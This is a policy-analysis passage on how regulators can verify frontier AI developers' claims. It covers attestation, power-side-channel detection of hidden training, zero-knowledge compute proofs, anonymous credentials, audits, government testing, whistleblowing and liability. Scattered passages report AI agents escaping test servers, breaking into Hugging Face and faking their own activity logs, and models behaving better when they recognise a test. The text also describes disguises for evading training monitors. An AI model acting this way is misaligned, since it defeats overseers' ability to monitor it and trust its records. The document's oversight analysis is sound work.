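This process, called attestation, could let a developer run an agreed safety test on a secret model and give the regulator only the score. Heim and colleagues add that a developer might prove in the same way that it did not train on a particular dataset. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these uses in commercial data centers.

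Some researchers want to build verification into the chips themselves. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, FlexHEG could support "negative claims", such as that a chip did not perform a certain operation, by accounting for all the chip's computation. An ordinary attestation can't support such claims because it shows only that an approved program ran, not that the developer did nothing else. But FlexHEG is at an early design stage, and even a finished version might cover only new chips.

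Signed results can't be trusted if someone has stolen the signing key. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a signing key from an Intel server processor. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A customer renting chips from Amazon doesn't have that access, but a developer with its own data center does, so signed results are least reliable for the companies that most need to be checked.

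A regulator could attach its own meter instead of relying on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught at least 98% of the training disguised by each method.

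A single power meter for the whole building would be more practical than probing every chip. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings per second.

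The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed for equally good results by 93% to 267%. At that rate, disguising a $140 million training run would add between $130 million and $370 million to its cost.

These results need testing in a real data center, since Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from one. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, so an alarm should lead to questions instead of a penalty.

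Detailed power readings carry their own privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. Their own detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. A regulator should use the slowest meter that works, because a slower meter is less likely to pick up secrets.

### Proving a total without revealing it

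A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer's figures satisfy a rule while keeping the figures secret. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in January, 3 × 10^25 in February and 2.5 × 10^25 in March. It could use such a proof to show that the run did not exceed 10^26 FLOP without revealing any of the monthly figures.

For each month, the developer sends the regulator a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the number but prevents the developer from changing it later. A common type has the form

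C = g^*x* · h^*r*,

where *x* is the month's FLOP and *r* is a random number that hides it. The values g and h are public, and are chosen so that nobody can work backward from C to *x*.

The regulator multiplies the three commitments. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the total, 7.5 × 10^25, which the regulator still can't see.

The developer then has to prove that the gap between 10^26 and this total isn't negative. It writes the gap as an 87-digit binary number, which is enough for any number up to about 1.5 × 10^26. It commits to each digit, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits represent the gap. A negative number can't be written this way, so a developer whose committed figures added up to more than 10^26 couldn't complete the proof.

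The regulator learns that the total is within the limit, but learns nothing about the training data, the model's design or how close the total is to the limit. An ordinary computer can produce this kind of proof in less than a second.

However, the proof covers only the numbers in the envelopes, not whether they match what the chips did. If the developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in February but committed to 3 × 10^25, the proof would still pass even though the true total was 1.25 × 10^26. It would also pass if the developer left out a second data center or counted part of the training as a separate project.

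A regulator could prevent the false February figure by requiring a protected meter to measure the computation and sign the commitment. The regulator would also need a complete list of the developer's chips and a clear rule about what counts as one run. The cryptography keeps the figures private, but their accuracy depends on hardware and inspections.

### The cost of proving training and test results

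A developer could also prove that it carried out every training calculation correctly on data it had committed to. This is far more expensive. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a $140 million training run would cost about $140 billion. Anyone can check a finished proof in seconds or less, so nearly all the cost falls on the developer.

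Proofs of training also reveal more than the proof of a total. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. They can, however, reveal only selected facts about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which a developer proves that it followed a policy on which data to use and reveals rough totals where necessary, without identifying individual examples.

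*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the burden by proving how the finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the test and proves the score. The auditor never sees the weights, but does have to know the model's basic design.

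Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each test covered 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 2.8 hours per test. A thousand tests would then take 2,800 chip-hours and cost about $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, a frontier developer could afford it.

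Short questions are a poor test of some dangers, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for long periods and used outside software. A test of similar behavior would therefore be much longer and would include events on other computers, which a proof of the model's calculations wouldn't cover.

A company might also want to prove that it answered a user with the model it had declared to regulators, rather than a cheaper or less safe one. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs, and says cost prevents their use with frontier models. That may change soon. One system that Xia and colleagues list takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Another, from the company Attestable, reportedly handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, or about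 39 seconds for 2,048 tokens. The systems differ in what they prove and how securely, so the comparison is rough. Proofs of training are likely to remain impractical for longer, because training is "substantially harder" to prove, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

### How an anonymous credential works

Zero-knowledge proofs can also protect users. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which person. In one version, someone who wanted to use an AI service would go through these steps:

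1. She shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government agency. The issuer records that someone has used this passport number, so she can't get a second credential, but not which credential it gave her.
2. Her phone creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When she opens an account, her phone proves to the AI company that it holds a private key matching one of the keys on the list. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
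4. The phone also combines her private key with the company's name to compute a code. She gets the same code every time she uses that company and a different one everywhere else.

The AI company sees a valid proof and a code. It can't work out the user's key from the code or link her accounts by sharing data with another company. The issuer knows she has a credential but not where she uses it, even if the issuer and the AI company cooperate.

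The code lets the company ban someone without knowing their name. If a user attacks a bank with the model, the company blocks her code. If she then opens an account with a different email address, her phone will produce the same code and the company will refuse her. Such a code could have exposed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account, if OpenAI had required credentials from all its users.

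Bans have limits, however. *Personhood credentials* recommends several competing issuers, so that no single issuer controls who can go online. Someone with credentials from three issuers could return twice after a ban. People can also sell or lend their credentials.

If the issuer protects privacy by not recording which credential belongs to whom, it can't easily cancel the credential on a lost or stolen phone. It could give people backup codes or make credentials expire quickly. But if a replacement comes with a new key, a banned user could evade the ban by claiming to have lost her phone and getting a new code. Preventing that requires either a way to carry the old code over to the new key or a record linking people to their credentials.

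A credential also can't hide what users reveal in other ways. Someone who pays by credit card gives the company their name, and a long conversation about work and family may identify a user just as well.

### What governments and companies have introduced since 2024

Much of the recent progress has been in age checks and official digital IDs. In July 2025, Google open-sourced its zero-knowledge software for age checks (Stapelberg, *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, 2025). A website can use such software to confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning their birth date. World, an identity project known for scanning people's irises, released a toolkit for similar proofs on phones in September 2026, according to McConvey's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026).

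European governments are also introducing digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official documents. Romania has launched one, as Liang (2026) reports in *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*. Germany will launch its own on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (2026).

A digital wallet isn't necessarily anonymous. In September, an EU-funded project was still testing how the wallets could work with privacy-preserving technology, according to Singal's *TrustED tests whether Europe's digital identity model can preserve privacy* (2026). An anonymous credential could replace some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ID checks, but it would have to prove more than that the user is human. For example, it might have to prove that they work for a recognized security firm.

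### Who may reverse anonymity

*Personhood credentials* argues that nobody should be able to trace a holder's activity, even if issuers and companies work together. It warns that a government that issued credentials could also force companies to hand over their records, so the system has to protect users from that too. China's state identity service offers no such protection from the government.

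The strict design leaves a serious gap when a user threatens someone's life. The company could ban the user, but it could give the police only a code and the conversation. The victim would also find it hard to sue an unknown person. *Personhood credentials* acknowledges that holding people liable for what their AI agents do depends on being able to identify them, and that its credential alone can't identify them.

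Cryptographers have designed credentials that a chosen authority can trace. A law could split the tracing key among a court, a privacy regulator and the issuer, and require at least two of them to agree before anyone learned a name. This would be a useful safeguard for reports about planned violence, because the police would have to persuade a judge that a conversation was alarming before learning who wrote it.

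The objection is that once the state can identify users, it may do so for more and more reasons, as Singapore's government did with its contact-tracing data. Hackers could also steal the keys, and people who knew a court could identify them might still avoid sensitive subjects.

Whether a credential should be traceable probably depends on what it unlocks. A security tester can reasonably accept that a court may identify them if they misuse a risky capability. If a company requires a credential for ordinary conversations, nobody should be able to trace it to the user.

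### What these checks can't decide

None of these methods can determine whether a model is dangerous. Two developers could each prove that they used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if one had trained a harmless translation model and the other had trained a model that could help design a virus. A signed test score shows that the developer ran the test honestly, but someone still has to choose the test and decide which score is acceptable. A model might also recognize the test and behave better than usual, and the proof of its score would still be valid.

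The checks also detect only what their designers thought to look for. A power meter set up to catch secret training would have had nothing to detect during the Hugging Face break-in. An engineer reading the agents' messages to each other could have seen that something was wrong without being told what to look for.

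## Audits, government testing and other rules that rely less on reports

Auditors, government testers and worried employees can notice dangers that a technical check was not designed to find. Rules that rely on such people can help at different stages between an incident and the response to it. Audits and whistleblowers can expose false reports, testers can find dangers the developer missed, and investigators can learn what a one-sentence incident report left out. Liability can make carelessness expensive for developers even if nobody files a report.

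### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company has to provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.

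The auditor's signed report must state whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. It must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. In the Illinois General Assembly's earlier version of the law, officials could request access to the report, but the company could still redact trade secrets and security details, so officials might never see the most important passage.

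METR describes this as an audit of procedure, because the law never directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model will help with biological weapons, and to have senior managers review the results before release. The auditor can check that both steps took place. The company could still pass if the model gave dangerous help and the managers released it anyway.

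An audit of procedure can still catch a lie. An auditor who has a company's internal test results can see if they contradict a published summary that describes a model as harmless. The auditor checks compliance with a part of the law that also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This makes truthful reporting more likely. The audit report needs little personal data beyond the names of the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have.

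The main weakness of audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting too many problems. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some plants got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew someone might recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Illinois could assign AI auditors too, though few firms have the necessary expertise.

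### Proposals for deeper audits

Other proposals would have outsiders examine the models themselves. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, a company should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, and test its most capable models at least every six months after that. It can skip the outside evaluators for a new model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The evaluators may need to see the model's written reasoning and use a version with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days.

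An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments to a 2025 draft of SB 53 that would have followed the California report's advice on third-party assessments. But the final law only requires large developers to state how much they involved outside evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the most detailed of these proposals, defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system, using several versions of the model and a limited amount of confidential information. A more extensive audit takes months and covers the company's wider practices. Auditors interview staff, do some continuous monitoring and read unredacted safety cases (the company's full arguments that its models are safe). At the highest level, auditors monitor the company continuously and look for attempts to deceive them.

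| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework | Documents the auditor reasonably needs | Every year |
| EU code of practice | Risks from a particular model | The model, possibly with few safeguards | At least 20 business days recommended |
| Lowest level in *Frontier AI Auditing* | One AI system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model and some confidential information | A few weeks |
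| Highest level in *Frontier AI Auditing* | The whole company, including its hardware | A full understanding of its systems and governance | Continuous |

A short audit of one public model could easily have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because a model that OpenAI used internally was mostly responsible. Continuous monitoring would have had a better chance of catching it. But deeper audits give more people access to training data, staff and details of weaknesses in safeguards, so a careless or dishonest auditor could do more damage. Audits at least don't require the government to hold any of this information.

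An industry-funded body could also oversee developers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. A Lawfare podcast compares the proposed body to FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US stockbrokers. Such a body could afford experts that a state agency can't, but other countries may not trust an American organization that the companies pay for.

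### The US testing framework of June 2026

Government testers don't have to trust the developer or an auditor it pays. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up classified testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period of government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers work with the government to decide whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

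The framework is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text rules out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

Ten days after signing the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. To keep serving Americans, it would have needed proof of nationality from every user, so restricting a model can create a new reason to collect identity information.

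The government was concerned about jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, according to GovConWire. Fox Business reports that an official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic then trained new safeguards, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them. CyberScoop reports that the new safeguards block these jailbreak techniques 99.9% of the time but also flag more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

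In this case, officials had evidence about the models themselves and enough power to get a problem fixed within three weeks. A report to Cal OES would have given them neither. But every customer lost access for 19 days, including people using the models to defend computer systems.

### Is the framework a license in practice?

The episode may also have made voluntary cooperation with the government less voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer can safely refuse the government's requests. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

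This argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but it relies on only two cases, a forced withdrawal and a delay. A true licensing system would also have rules about which models need approval and how to get it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an executive order can create such a system only by using powers Congress has already granted.

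Without rules, the situation may be worse than licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting the company in court over a defense contract, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted for safety or revenge. The think tank also warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

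Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, they refused to release key documents even after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers.

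De Mooy considers government review before release reasonable in principle and suggests how to make it less arbitrary. Export rules for encryption have long published the key lengths that trigger controls while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. AI officials could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep the tests classified. De Mooy would also:

- set a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power
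- give the company written reasons and a right to appeal
- publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

These changes would cost officials little and would not help anyone cheat on a test.

These rules would not solve the shortage of testers. The federal testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference, while others hope the White House connection will bring more money.

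Even good testers can miss a danger outside the model they are examining. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in were already under way when officials approved GPT-5.6, and agents running on a version of that model took part. There is no public sign that the review detected this. The 30-day window comes before a release, so officials might never test a model that a company keeps for internal use.

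### Investigating after an incident

Officials can also leave most information with the developer and demand it only when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed giving Cal OES the power to compel records and testimony, which would allow this, and the office could also publish its findings. These powers would help most with understanding incidents, since SB 53 allows reports that barely explain what happened.

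Suppose eight developers each sent the state detailed logs of their agents' activity every quarter. Officials would receive 32 sensitive files a year, most of them about uneventful months. If officials had investigative powers instead, they could demand one company's logs for the few weeks before an incident, so fewer secrets could leak. The company could also challenge the demand before a judge, and that chance to object would make the law easier to defend under the Fourth Amendment.

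California's attorney general can already investigate companies, as his subpoena to OpenAI shows, but LawAI argues that AI incidents need powers designed for them.

An investigation can begin only after officials learn of an incident, and it often comes too late to limit the damage. The attorney general served his subpoena more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Records may also be incomplete or false by then. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so investigators would need copies that the agents couldn't access.

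### Whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers

An employee can reveal an incident that the company hid and the auditor missed. SB 53 gives the strongest protection to employees in California who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

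LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 extends California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who reasonably believe that their employer broke a law.

The difference matters when something is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer who maintained OpenAI's test servers, but had no safety role, had seen agents escaping in May. SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report even the later break-in, so the engineer couldn't have claimed that OpenAI had broken a reporting rule. They might have argued that the agents' hacking violated a computer crime law, but they would have had to make that legal judgment before risking their job. A colleague on the safety team wouldn't have needed a violation of the law, but would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape pointed to a catastrophic risk.

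In July 2025, a draft of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Leaving out contractors is a real loss because developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

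Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Without them, a fired employee may decide that an expensive lawsuit isn't worth it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, agree that the protections fall short as written, but think the state could improve them through interpretation. For example, it could treat a security engineer as someone who "addresses" the risk of incidents.

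Illinois copied California's narrow definition but gave employees more places to report, including its emergency management agency and a state hotline. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosures of violations. METR notes that this provision doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

Whistleblower protection places very little burden on the public and doesn't require a government file on anyone else. The person who comes forward bears most of the risk. Both states require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but if only six people knew about a test result, managers could probably guess who reported it. Officials also can't count on someone speaking up in time, or at all.

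### Protecting companies that report

A company may stay silent because reporting would expose it to penalties. A safe harbor, which waives some penalties for those who report, can make disclosure more likely, as aviation regulators found with pilots.

Suppose a developer must report an incident, and the report would show that it broke its own safety framework. If it reports, it pays a $1 million penalty for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and officials find out, it pays that penalty plus another $1 million for not reporting. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs an average of $400,000, so the developer expects to save money by not reporting. If a safe harbor waived the first penalty for developers that report, reporting would cost nothing and so be cheaper than silence. Raising the chance of discovery above 50% would also make reporting cheaper, which is one way audits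 and whistleblowers can support a reporting law.

Under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by presuming good faith when companies report all their incidents, and by monitoring those companies instead of fining them. A full safe harbor would protect them from sanctions.

The protection should not cover deliberate violations or companies that keep reporting the same problem without fixing it. It may have little effect if the fines are small, because a company with billions in revenue probably worries less about a $1 million fine than about bad publicity, lawsuits or an order to shut down a model.

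### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful whether or not it files reports. Liability doesn't require the government to keep a central file, because courts collect evidence only about the accident in dispute. The Illinois law doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $50 million in harm, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the measure saves it an average of only $5 million. The developer would do better financially by skipping it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper.

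| Developer | Average saving from the $10 million measure | Does it pay to buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $5 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Has $500 million and no insurance | $5 million | No |
| Has $500 million and insurance for the full $5 billion | Up to $50 million in lower premiums | Yes, if the insurer can verify the measure |

Compulsory insurance could restore the developer's incentive to adopt the safety measure. An insurer that set premiums at the average cost of claims would charge $100 million without the measure and $50 million with it. Even the lower premium would equal a tenth of the developer's assets, so the requirement might drive some small companies out of business. The insurer would also need to inspect the developer's safeguards, so insurance would shift part of the private information problem to the insurer instead of eliminating it.

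Insurers also have few past accidents to estimate the risk from, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. They may refuse to cover the worst cases, and some catastrophes would exceed their assets too. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. If a break-in had carried a 1% risk of a $5 billion disaster, a court could add $50 million. The company would then pay while it still had the money, but judges would find it very hard to estimate such a risk.

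The law is also unsettled when an AI agent causes the damage. LawAI sees a plausible argument that the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers the recent break-ins, but courts would have to decide whose intent counts when no human chose the target. LawAI wants Congress to amend the act to cover companies that recklessly cause break-ins through their agents.

### Comparing the designs and combining them

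The ratings in this table are judgments about rules for AI developers.

| Design | Personal data collected | Ability to detect false claims | Speed | Burden on companies | Dependence on state expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reporting | Little | Low | 24 hours to 15 days after an incident | Low | High, because officials must interpret the reports |
| Independent audits | Little, though deep audits involve staff interviews | Medium for procedure, higher for deep audits | Yearly in Illinois | Medium to high | Low |
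| Government testing | Little | High for the dangers it tests | Before release | Medium | Very high |
| Licensing | Little, unless access depends on who the user is | High if it includes testing | Before release | High | Very high |
| Investigation after an incident | Some, about the people involved | High | Weeks or months after an incident | Low until an incident, then high | High |
| Whistleblower protection | Little, but it may expose the whistleblower | High if someone comes forward | Unpredictable | Low | Medium, because officials must assess the claim |
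| Safe harbor | No more than reporting | Low | May lead to earlier reports | Low | High, as with reporting |
| Liability and insurance | Some, held by courts and insurers | Medium | Years for a lawsuit, though the incentive works earlier | Depends on the risk | Low |

Most advocates want to combine several of these designs. After the summer's break-ins, a director of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate, more information about internal use and a government ready to respond. ARI's federal blueprint adds minimum safety standards and independent checks. According to De Mooy, a federal bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would combine disclosure, independent audits and security testing.

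The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, provided the government disclosed each use of the power and courts could review it. California's November recommendations also pair wider reporting with independent testing and a shutdown power. These two proposals do the most to help officials act on a serious danger once they learn of it.
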